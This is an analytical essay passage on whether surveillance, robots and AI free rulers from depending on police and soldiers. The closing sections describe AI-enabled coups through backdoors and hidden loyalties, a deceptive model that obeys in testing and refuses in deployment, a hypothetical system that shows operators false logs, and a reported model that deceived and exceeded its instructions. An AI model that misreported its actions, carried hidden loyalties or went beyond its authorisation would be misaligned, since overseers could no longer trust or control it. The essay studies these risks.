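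Suppose somebody believes he has a 10% chance of being punished each time he breaks a rule. If he were right, his chance of going unpunished would be about 12% over twenty offences and about 0.5% over fifty. After fifty unpunished offences, he therefore has good reason to think the real risk is much lower. The ruler can raise his estimate again only by punishing more people, which requires enforcers.

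The evidence on whether self-censorship fades is mixed. Penney found that views of the terrorism articles were still falling more than a year after the leaks, at least when the Hamas article was excluded. Sören Preibusch, who studied Bing searches and the use of privacy software after the same leaks, found that people soon went back to their old habits. Chen and Zhan's evidence is more relevant to dictatorships, but it concerns routine compliance. People may stop worrying about a camera at a road crossing and still be afraid to join a protest, where the punishment is much worse.

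### Preference falsification

People who hide their opinions from the police also hide them from the ruler and from each other. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989), he argues that people who dislike their government hide their dislike as long as the opposition looks weak, so a government that seems secure can collapse after the opposition appears to grow slightly.

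Suppose a society has ten people. One will protest alone, two will join if they see two others protesting, and the next six need to see three, four, five, six, seven and eight others respectively. The tenth will never join. The first person protests, nobody follows, and the country looks stable. Now suppose a small insult makes one of the two people who needed to see two protesters willing to join just one. There are then two protesters, so the third person joins, then the fourth, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. People's opinions have barely changed, and a survey the day before would have shown a contented country.

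Kuran applied the theory to Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never* (1991), arguing that people who hid their views had made governments they despised seem invincible. The 1989 protests in Leipzig fit this well. The Stasi knew that people there were discontented, but it could not know how many would protest once they saw others protesting, and the marchers may not have known either. The theory is hard to test because nobody can measure in advance how many others must act before a given person will.

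Digital surveillance might solve the ruler's problem of not knowing what people think, as Xu argues, because people reveal a great deal in searches and messages that they would never tell an official. It works best while people don't expect anyone to read their searches and messages. Once they do, they become careful in those too, as some of the Wikipedia readers in Penney's study probably did. Software that learns from their posts will then classify cautious people as loyal.

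### The panopticon bluff

Anastasopoulos and Lian call the claim that AI sees everything a "panopticon bluff". While people believe it, the government gets more obedience than its actual monitoring could produce, which they call a "dictator's dividend". They argue that visible mistakes can end this extra obedience. The misused health codes in Henan and the women who defied the cameras in Tehran showed people that such systems could be manipulated or defied. Anastasopoulos and Lian also cite research showing that people rely less on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, and they urge democracies to publicise such failures.

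That research is a weak guide here, because people can ignore a forecast they distrust but may still face the police after being seen by a camera they distrust. The effect also depends on which mistakes people see. If the system misses offenders, people learn that they can get away with things. If it picks out harmless people, others may become more frightened, but they also have less reason to obey if obedience doesn't protect them. The Chinese and Iranian governments could still arrest or shoot people after their systems had failed in public.

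### How many enforcers fear can replace

Suppose 1,000 people want to join a banned march, the police can arrest 20, and each person will stay at home if he thinks his chance of arrest is above 5%. If everyone expects a crowd of 100, the risk looks like 20%, so nobody comes and the police arrest nobody. If everyone expects all 1,000, the risk looks like 2%, so they all come. The tipping point is an expected crowd of 400. The same police force can deter everyone or no one, depending on the turnout people expect. This is why the fall in expected turnout may be the most important result in Xu's experiment.

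Cameras can move the tipping point. If they record who marched, and the police can arrest 60 people over the following month, each person's risk of arrest in a crowd of 1,000 rises to 6% and the march doesn't happen. The government needs fewer people on the day because it can spread the arrests over time. But the threat is only credible if people expect the government to still be in power a month later. The government still needs enforcers who can act that day against a crowd that might bring it down.

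When people expect to be watched, a state therefore needs many fewer people to watch them and makes somewhat fewer arrests, but it still needs police whom people have seen punish others. China has not relied on fear alone. Xu's earlier work found that arrests of activists rose with digital surveillance, and SSRC's *Under Watchful Eyes* lists officers assigned to track former prisoners and past protesters. The reduction in personnel is probably largest for everyday obedience, where punishments are small and few people resist together.

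A ruler can also make his enforcers expect to be watched, as Bentham intended with the under-keepers of his panopticon. A soldier who believes that software reads his messages may not ask his comrades whether they would refuse an order, so each soldier keeps expecting the others to obey. This would make mutiny harder to organise even if the soldiers were no more loyal. The ruler would still need somebody to punish the first soldiers who refused.

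## The tasks that still needed people, and which of them machines can do

A ruler whose subjects expect to be watched can make fewer arrests, but he still needs people to make the arrests that keep them afraid. People kept part of the work in all ten cases:

| Case | What the technology took over | What people still did | Who they were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine guns, railways and telegraph in the colonies | Much of the killing in battle, moving troops and news | Collecting taxes, judging disputes, policing villages | Mostly African and Indian soldiers, police and chiefs |
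| Railways and mass armies in Europe | Moving food and ammunition | Fighting, in far larger numbers, and catching deserters | Conscripts from the ruler's own population |
| Air control in Iraq | Reaching and bombing distant villages | Finding out who had offended, occupying towns | British officers, local levies, Indian and Iraqi soldiers |
| Mechanized armies | Moving and protecting soldiers | Telling insurgents from civilians | Foot patrols, local police, tribal allies |
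| Dutch population registry | Knowing where people lived | Making arrests, finding people in hiding | German and Dutch police, bounty hunters |
| Stasi card indexes | Checking whether someone already had a file | Informing, reading letters, listening to calls | 91,015 staff and at least 109,000 informants |
| Tear gas and water cannon | Driving crowds back without shooting | Protecting the gas crews, arresting people | Trained police units |
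| Internet censorship in China | Filtering posts | Judging difficult posts, writing propaganda | Company employees and civil servants |
| Facial recognition | Recognising known people | Checking alarms, arresting, gathering local news | Police, informants, grid attendants |
| Expecting to be watched | Deterring people without an arrest | Punishing enough people to keep the threat believable | Police |

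In the first six cases, machines and filing systems mostly took over killing at a distance, moving people and supplies, and keeping records. People still did the arresting, guarding and judging, and supplied the local knowledge. A machine gun hits whoever is in front of it, so it can't do the work of an arrest, which means seizing one particular person alive, even if he fights back. Local knowledge comes from people who can stop sharing it, as Iraqis did when the 101st Division was about to leave.

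Machines can now do some of the judging and recognising that once needed people, though arresting and guarding have changed much less. The Dutch registry replaced local knowledge of people's addresses. In Chinese censorship and facial recognition, software made some of the judgments, such as which posts to block and whose face matched a blacklist.

### When cheaper searching needs more staff

Suppose a police department handles 1,000 cases a year. In each case, finding the person takes 60 hours, arresting him takes 20 and guarding him takes 120. That comes to 200,000 hours a year, and if each employee works 1,600 hours a year, the department needs 125 people.

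Software that did all the finding would cut this to 88 people. Better software could not cut it further, because each case would still take 140 hours of arresting and guarding. If easier searches led the department to pursue 43% more cases, it would need as many people as before. With three times as many cases, it would need 263 people, more than twice as many as before.

Automating the guarding would save more labor. Some governments already use electronic ankle tags to watch people at home instead of in a cell. If a tag replaced the 120 hours of guarding with 10 hours of monitoring, the department would need 57 people, or 19 if finding were automated too. This is the strongest case for a large fall in staff, but tags only work on people who leave them on. Staff would have to go after the rest, and a government that fears an uprising may not want its opponents at home.

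### Reading messages and watching video

The Stasi employed thousands of people to read letters and listen to calls. Software can now transcribe calls, and language models can summarise them and pick out the ones worth a closer look. Reading and listening are probably the tasks in which machines can replace the most people, though someone still has to decide what to do about a suspicious call.

Armies had the same problem with video. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes how drones in Iraq and Afghanistan recorded far more footage than analysts could watch. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images. Keeping up would have taken about 31,000 analysts, which was impractical. The Pentagon's Project Maven, which began in 2017, trained software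 to find vehicles, people and other objects in drone footage, and analysts check what it marks. Much of this software therefore does work that nobody did before.

Finding an object is also easier than knowing what it means. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 American raid in Syria on the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that the soldiers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and blew off a third man's right arm. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim.

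### Choosing military targets

The Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir and others, shows possible targets on a map, suggests which aircraft or guns could hit them, and sends requests to commanders for approval. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University, makes the strongest claim about how much labour it saves. The study reports that in exercises, a US Army corps using Maven used about 20 people to match the performance of the targeting cell of over 2,000 staff that the US had in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

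That would be a cut of 99%, but it compares an exercise with a war, and the study relies heavily on interviews with people who built or used the system. Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led the corps's work on Maven, has claimed a smaller saving. He said that Maven let staff plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq War with a tenth of the people, according to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, which cites *The Economist*. He was talking about planning a whole operation, so both claims could be true.

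The United States used Maven in its war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. It helped American forces strike over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who said the number of users had doubled since January, from about 50,000. Many of them probably use it for only part of their work, so the increase doesn't show that targeting now takes more people. The figures show that the military has used the labour saved to strike more targets.

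By July the American commander in the region had reportedly told Washington that his forces had hit most of the targets on their list, yet Iran was still fighting in November. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment as saying that officers have very little time to check the system's recommendations. On the first day of the war, an American strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. News reports blamed old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not published its findings.

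Maven also needs engineers. At least 21 companies supplied software or services for the exercises, and when a change in the weather made the software less accurate, soldiers had to work with the developers to improve it. Other people fly and arm the aircraft. The Pentagon's chief AI officer has questioned whether the military's supply lines could support such a pace for months or years. Maven has so far replaced staff officers and analysts, but it does not help an army hold a country after bombing it.

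### Drones and ground robots in Ukraine

The small attack drones that both sides use in Ukraine need far fewer people than the large American ones. Each takes only a few soldiers to launch, steer and repair. By 2025 some could steer themselves for the last part of the flight, after a pilot had picked the target. But both armies use so many drones that whole units do nothing but operate them.

Ukraine also uses ground robots, mostly small vehicles on wheels or tracks, to deliver supplies, bring back wounded soldiers and sometimes fight. They carried out more than 25,000 missions in August 2026, about 800 a day, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. The outlet belongs to a Ukrainian government project and has a reason to present the robots favourably, but Ukraine's orders also suggest heavy use. Ukraine ordered more than 22,000 robots in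 the first seven months of the year, according to the same outlet's *US Military Invests $115 Million in Ground Robots*.

Soldiers steer most of these robots by remote control, though that is starting to change. *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a robot that drove itself almost 20 kilometres. Troops had to scan the route beforehand, and the crew watched for mines and Russian drones during the trip. *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (Katola, 2026) describes a longer mission, which the manufacturer, Tencore, calls the first of its kind. Software replaced the driver in both cases, but soldiers still prepared the mission.

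Fighting without soldiers has gone less well. In the autumn of 2026, Ukraine sent 28 armed robots and no infantry against Russian positions near the town of Lyman, and Russian drones stopped them, according to Axe (2026) in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*. Axe thinks the next attempt might succeed because Ukraine is building robots by the tens of thousands. The details are uncertain because the account comes from Russian sources, as Defense Express notes in *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*.

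People also have to replace the robots that break or that the enemy destroys. Ukraine says its forces struck more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, forcing Russia to use soldiers and armoured vehicles for supply runs again. But the Ukrainian General Staff counts only 3,213 since 2022 (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). The two figures may use different definitions of a hit.

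A ruler's robots would last much longer on a city street than robots do near Lyman, because protesters rarely have drones or anti-tank weapons. But robots in Ukraine are mostly used for carrying, scouting and killing. A robot that can deliver ammunition to a trench can't necessarily search a flat or work out which of its five occupants the police are looking for.

### Police robots, prisons and borders

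Police have used robots for decades to handle bombs, and more recently to film and patrol. In 2016 Dallas police killed a gunman with explosives carried by a remote-controlled robot. In 2023 New York police put a wheeled robot in the Times Square subway station. Officers had to accompany it, it could not climb stairs, and the city withdrew it after a few months. Robots have improved a lot since then, but police still need officers to arrest somebody who resists.

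Soldiers can operate less-lethal weapons from a distance. In 2022 the Israeli army installed remote-controlled guns at two places in the West Bank. The guns fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped rounds. Officers with shields no longer have to protect the shooter, but a soldier still operates the gun and others have to reload it.

In prisons, cameras with suitable software can alert staff to a fight or a prisoner who has collapsed. They could reduce the number of guards needed to watch prisoners, as Bentham hoped his round prison would. Staff still have to stop fights, bring meals and take prisoners to court.

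Borders are easier to automate, because anyone crossing outside a checkpoint is suspicious. In 2021 Israel finished a new barrier around Gaza with cameras, sensors and remote-controlled guns. On 7 October 2023 Hamas used drones to disable many of the cameras and guns, broke through in dozens of places and killed about 1,200 people. The army had too few soldiers nearby to stop them. Israel relied on the barrier too much because it had worked well enough for years, but most borders never face an attack like that.

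### American immigration enforcement, 2025–26

The United States has recently tried new software for finding people on a large scale. In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which finds, arrests and deports foreigners who have no right to stay, gave Palantir a contract worth almost $30 million for a system called ImmigrationOS, according to TechRadar's *Palantir to develop “ImmigrationOS” for ICE to speed up deportations*. ICE also uses a Palantir tool called ELITE.

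According to *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026), ELITE maps possible targets, compiles a file on each and scores how likely an address is to be current. It draws on government databases, data brokers and the internet. Officers also use it to find areas where many possible targets live. The Department of Homeland Security, which runs ICE, describes it more narrowly as a source of standardised address data. Under either description, it does the job that the Dutch registry did for the German police, with data from many more sources.

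ICE added staff while it was using the software. Congress gave it $75 billion in the summer of 2025, and in January 2026 the department announced that it had more than doubled its officers and agents, from 10,000 to 22,000 (Government Executive, 2026). Federal workforce data published the same week showed a much smaller rise. According to NOTUS's *New Federal Workforce Database Contradicts Noem’s Claim of 12,000 New ICE Agents*, ICE had hired 7,114 people since Trump took office and lost 1,746, a net gain of 5,368.

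The data may have lagged behind the hiring. In April ICE's acting head told Congress that the agency had 30,215 staff, including about 11,000 new officers and agents (Lyons, 2026, in *The Fiscal Year 2027 Budget for the U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement*). By July it had about 29,000, roughly 8,000 more than in January 2025, according to Raw Story's *ICE bleeding staff at record rate as firings and resignations soar* (2026). That is a large increase, nearly 40%, but well short of doubling.

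The other tasks grew as well. Lyons's testimony lists over 1,800 new attorneys to argue deportation cases, over 11,000 vehicles and a more than tenfold increase in agreements that let local police help enforce immigration law. Lyons also asks for money for 41,500 detention beds. If one guard post covered 50 detainees and needed five guards to staff it, those beds would require about 4,150 guards. Many would work for private companies or local jails, so they would not appear in ICE's own staff figures.

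In the year to September 2026, ICE made over 491,000 arrests and deported 483,200 people, both records (Rahman, 2026, *ICE Touts Record Arrest Numbers Days After Trump Called Policy ‘Too Tough’*). Deportations rose 9% over the previous year, much less than staff numbers did, though new recruits need time to train. Arrests averaged about 1,350 a day. The White House had pushed for 3,000, according to ABC News' *ICE loosened training standards for thousands of officers, internal watchdog finds* (2026).

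Hiring quickly caused problems. The department's inspector general found that ICE had cut basic training for recruits without police experience from 543 hours to 297, and could find no analysis behind the decision (MPR News, *Trump's ICE hiring surge came with steep cuts to officer training*, 2026). ICE restored the longer course in July 2026. Some recruits got access to ELITE before they had passed their background checks (Loftus, *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, 2026). About 2,900 people left in the first half of 2026, more than half of them by resigning. Haddad calculated from federal data that three in ten of the new officers had left by August (*The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year*, 2026).

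The software probably didn't cause the hiring. Congress paid for more officers because the government wanted at least a million deportations a year, and the government would probably have hired them without ELITE. ELITE may still save labour, but nobody has published how many more officers ICE would have needed without it. In China, police departments that bought facial recognition hired slightly fewer officers. ICE's growth fits the example of the police department that triples its cases. A government that wants many more arrests can use software to find people, but it still has to hire, train and keep officers to make the arrests.

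## Does AI continue the trend or break it?

AI could continue the pattern of surveillance tools and enforcement staff growing together. ICE bought software that finds people and then hired thousands more officers, much as the Stasi grew thirtyfold while building up its card indexes. But AI could also break with earlier technology. A Maxim gun or a bomber let one person do the work of many, but that person could still refuse to use it. Software that chooses a target, connected to a machine that acts on the choice, could make that person unnecessary. Some writers expect this to end rulers' dependence on enforcers, while others expect rulers to depend on different people instead.

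### The case for a break

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve people's interests tolerably well largely because they need people. Even a totalitarian state needs people in its security services. It can't do too much harm to its soldiers and police, or to the groups they come from, because they could overthrow it or stand aside while somebody else does. Officers and whole units can also refuse particular orders. Automating the security services would weaken both restraints, and better surveillance and autonomous weapons would make protest less of a threat.

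Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to taxes. If AI did most of the work, a state could live off the profits of AI companies, much as some governments live off oil. These governments need little from their citizens and can buy the support of the elite and the army. The comparison is limited because an oil state with a human army still has to buy the army's loyalty. Saudi Arabia has plenty of oil, but its rulers have still relied on family ties and a second armed force to protect themselves from their own soldiers.

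A ruler might not have to buy the loyalty of an army of machines. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes a dictator who builds a police force and an army of drones and robots designed to follow his orders, and can then rely on a much smaller group of supporters. Human supporters can become disloyal, but a dictator with an AI model that obeyed him well could store a copy and use it to keep replenishing his workforce. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to scriptures and constitutions, which have helped religions and states last for centuries because people can copy the text unchanged.

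They also give figures, meant for ordinary manual work, that suggest a robot force could be cheap. A robot can work almost around the clock, about five times the hours of an employee on a forty-hour week. When they wrote, the best humanoid robots cost around $100,000 each, to which they add $25,000 a year for electricity, computing and repairs. In a country of ten million people with 20 enforcers per 1,000 inhabitants, 40,000 robots could cover the hours of all 200,000 enforcers for $4 billion plus $1 billion a year. No robot can yet do most of an enforcer's job, so this calculation shows only that money need not be the obstacle once one can.

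In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar considered who might use AI to seize power. A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey him personally, even when his orders are illegal. People inside an AI company could train a hidden loyalty to themselves into systems that the army later buys. A small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a coup or hack the forces that might stop it. Coups have usually required many soldiers to take part or at least stay in their barracks, and all of these routes would reduce the number of soldiers needed.

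AI could break the trend well before machines do all the work. Suppose a ruler has 100,000 enforcers, only 1% of whom would fire on a peaceful crowd. If putting down an uprising takes 10,000 enforcers, the 1,000 who are willing are too few. If machines let 50 operators do the same job, he has twenty times as many willing people as he needs. He still has to find out who they are, but he can ask for volunteers. Air control in 1920s Iraq needed few men, which is partly why the RAF kept bombing after one of its senior officers gave up his post in protest.

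### The case for continuity

People also expected earlier tools to greatly reduce the labour needed for control. An American gas company advertised in the interwar years that one man with its products could rout a thousand, and in 1954 Andreski thought that holding down the whole world would soon be fairly easy. These forecasts are weak evidence about AI, because gas guns and aircraft could not make any of the judgements that control requires. They are better evidence about the forecasters, many of whom had something to sell. In the historical cases, rulers used the labour they saved to do more, as when the Stasi watched more people and the American military hit more targets.

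A ruler's opponents can get new technology too. The Maxim gun let small armies defeat large ones until both sides had it. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a swarm of drones currently costs much less to build and operate than to defend against, so rebels with a foreign supplier might use them to destroy a ruler's expensive robots. Unarmed protesters would gain much less, and a government could try to control the supply of drones, as European governments did with rifles in Africa.

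The most important argument for continuity is that machines make new groups of people indispensable. Somebody has to design and update the software, make the chips, run the data centres, repair the robots and give them orders. These people may work for a company the ruler does not control. Veitch (2025) notes in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that Palantir's chief technology officer said in 2021 that the company's mission was to become "the US government's central operating system". A government that ran its police on one supplier's system would find it hard to overrule that supplier.

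Each group's power depends on how quickly its refusal takes effect. Suppose the mechanics of a robot police force go on strike and 1% of the working robots break down each day. Half the force would still be running after 69 days, which gives the ruler time to train new mechanics. In Leipzig in 1989 the police withdrew within an evening, and no replacements could have arrived in time. The engineers who control the software could act just as fast, because one faulty update could stop every robot at once.

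A ruler's robots could be turned against him. MacAskill and Moorhouse list several ways to take over an automated army, including backdoors, secret instructions that insiders add to the software, and hacking by a foreign enemy. They point out that a cyber-attack can give the attacker control of an army, whereas other attacks only destroy it. A ruler who no longer had to fear mutiny would therefore have to worry more about his suppliers.

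The need for engineers to run the machines is a good reason to think rulers will go on depending on somebody, but it is less reassuring for the rest of the population. A ruler can watch a few hundred engineers and pay them well more easily than 100,000 soldiers, and AI may take over much of the engineers' work too. Soldiers who refuse to shoot a crowd save it, at least that day, whereas engineers who seize control of the machines may replace the ruler and keep using them against the population.

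### Can a machine be loyal?

Veitch, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, thinks AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Such states control people with threats, and nobody can put an AI agent (software that carries out tasks by itself) on trial or in prison. An agent may also move to another computer or copy itself. A government can't appeal to an agent's honour, patriotism or commitment to the Party either. Veitch concludes that "machine loyalty" will be "no loyalty at all", even though training can produce an imitation of these feelings.

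Veitch's point about punishment matters only if AI systems pursue aims that their owners did not intend. Rulers threaten and flatter soldiers because soldiers have interests of their own, such as staying alive and not shooting their relatives. A machine that reliably followed orders would need neither threats nor flattery, and a ruler who noticed it misbehaving in time could switch it off and install another. Veitch expects AI systems to pursue unintended aims because he thinks autonomous systems will develop in ways nobody can predict or align. Whether he is right depends on how well developers can make models follow instructions.

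Recent evidence on this is mixed. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it told users about its work (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026). According to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026), the model showed what the company regarded as a high level of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back. IANS adds that OpenAI agents had also accessed American and Australian government websites in ways the company had not intended, though nobody has linked those incidents to this model.

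Other tests show that obedience can improve quickly. In an OpenAI test that counted mishaps such as deleting data or sharing a dashboard too widely, the company's GPT-6 Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and about 75% less often than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. But OpenAI said in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that it was still investigating a trend that could make it harder to monitor models by reading their written reasoning.

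These tests covered office work and web browsing, which are very different from policing a hostile city. They also don't measure quite what a tyrant would want, because OpenAI trains its models to refuse harmful requests, while a tyrant would want a model that stayed within its orders and never refused them. Still, the cancelled release shows that a leading developer could not reliably get this kind of obedience in late 2026, and that it could detect the failure before selling the product.

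A ruler could tolerate many small failures, because most of the victims would be ordinary people whose complaints he could ignore. If 10,000 police robots each made 100 decisions a day, and one decision in 100,000 went wrong, there would be ten errors a day. Reducing errors by 89% would leave about one.

A ruler who relied on AI to coerce people would have to worry about false reports. Rulers already struggle with officials who adjust figures to please them, and a machine that misreports its own actions would be harder to catch. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a hypothetical nuclear command system that shows its operators perfect logs of security checks while its internal processes move towards a launch. A human saboteur usually has a motive that secret police know how to look for, such as a grievance or an ideology. Informants could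 not warn the ruler about a system like this, because it would not confide in anyone.

### A thousand soldiers and a thousand copies

Copies of one model would also fail differently from soldiers. Suppose a ruler orders 1,000 soldiers to fire on a crowd, and each has a 30% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. Almost certainly, between 250 and 350 will refuse. If he instead gives the order to 1,000 robots that all run the same model, and that model has a 30% chance of refusing, either all 1,000 will refuse or none will.

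The average number of refusals is 300 in both cases, but the ruler's prospects are very different. Real soldiers fall somewhere in between, because men in the same unit tend to act together. The table therefore includes ten companies of 100 men, each of which obeys or refuses as a whole:

| Who receives the order | Average number refusing | Chance that at least 600 obey | Chance that at least 800 obey |
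|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 soldiers who decide separately | 300 | almost 100% | almost 0% |
| Ten companies that each act as one | 300 | 85% | 38% |
| 1,000 identical copies | 300 | 70% | 70% |

A ruler is better off with the soldiers who decide separately if he needs only 600 to obey, but with the copies if he needs 800. The copies suit a ruler who needs nearly everyone to obey, which is when human enforcers have been most likely to fail him.

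The example assumes that all the copies have the same instructions and the same information, and that chance plays no part in how each one responds. In reality, robots on different streets would see different things, and many models give varying answers to the same question. If each copy refused independently and at random, about 300 would refuse, just like the soldiers. But the ruler could repeat the order, and about 90 would refuse a second time, 27 a third and 8 a fourth. A soldier who has refused once usually has a reason and will probably refuse again.

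The example also leaves out the ruler's greatest advantage, which is that he could test the model first. He could give the order to a copy in a simulation and retrain the model until it obeyed, whereas he can't rehearse a massacre with soldiers to learn who would take part. But the test is useful only if the model behaves the same way in the street. A deceptive model could obey in the simulation and refuse the real order, and then all 1,000 robots would refuse at once.

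A ruler could protect himself by using AI models from two suppliers, much as the rulers Quinlivan studied kept a second armed force to watch the first. The two models would be less likely to fail together. He would depend on two sets of engineers, but neither could bring him down as easily as a single supplier could.

### Fewer workers or fewer people who could bring him down

AI could reduce the total labour a ruler needs without reducing the number of people whose loyalty he needs, or the reverse. He needs the loyalty of those who, if they refused together to cooperate, would bring him down before he could replace them.

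Suppose a ruler has 100,000 enforcers, of whom 60,000 read messages, listen to calls and watch cameras, and 40,000 are armed. If software replaces 55,000 of the first group, he needs only 45,000 people. But he depends on the armed men as much as before, because they can still overthrow him or let a crowd do it, though he can now afford to pay them better. Chinese internet censorship is an example. The censors whose work software is taking over could never have brought down the government, and few of their employers asked for party membership.

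Suppose a ruler keeps all 100,000 of his police and buys 5,000 armed robots, enough to put down a crowd or a police mutiny. He needs slightly more workers in total, because the robots need mechanics. The police still patrol and make arrests, and they can still be lazy or corrupt. A police strike would lose him money and weaken public order, but it would no longer bring him down. If the robots obey, he needs far fewer loyal enforcers even though he employs more people.

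The second change may be technically easier than replacing the police as a whole. Guarding a palace or firing on a crowd takes less judgement than finding and arresting one man in a block of flats, and robots in Ukraine already carry weapons. A mutinous army is harder to fight than a crowd because it has its own drones and anti-tank weapons. Robots might therefore let a ruler stop depending on his riot police long before he could stop depending on his generals.

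### What would distinguish a break from a continuation

The clearest sign that AI had broken the trend would be a government that survived a mass refusal by its human enforcers because machines did the work instead. In a city like Leipzig in 1989, machines would clear the streets after the police went home. A change in the number of enforcers would not settle the question, whether it was a fall or a rise. Software could replace thousands of clerks while the ruler still depended on soldiers, and a ruler with a few thousand obedient robots might still hire more police.

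Anyone counting on the police to refuse orders would need early signs that AI was making the police unnecessary. Rulers buy loyalty with good wages, housing and jobs for relatives, and they recruit guards from their own tribe or sect. If a ruler cut these privileges while buying armed robots, and stayed in power, that would show he no longer needed his guards' goodwill. If engineers and their families began to receive the privileges instead, and the secret police began to vet them as closely as officers, the ruler would have come to depend on engineers. In January 2026 Iran's government had AI cameras in its streets and still brought in militiamen from abroad, which suggests that AI has not broken the trend there.

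Another factor is how long an automated force could run after its makers stopped helping. If a robot police force kept working for a year after its supplier cut it off, the ruler would have plenty of time to find new engineers, so the supplier would have much less power over him than soldiers had over earlier rulers.
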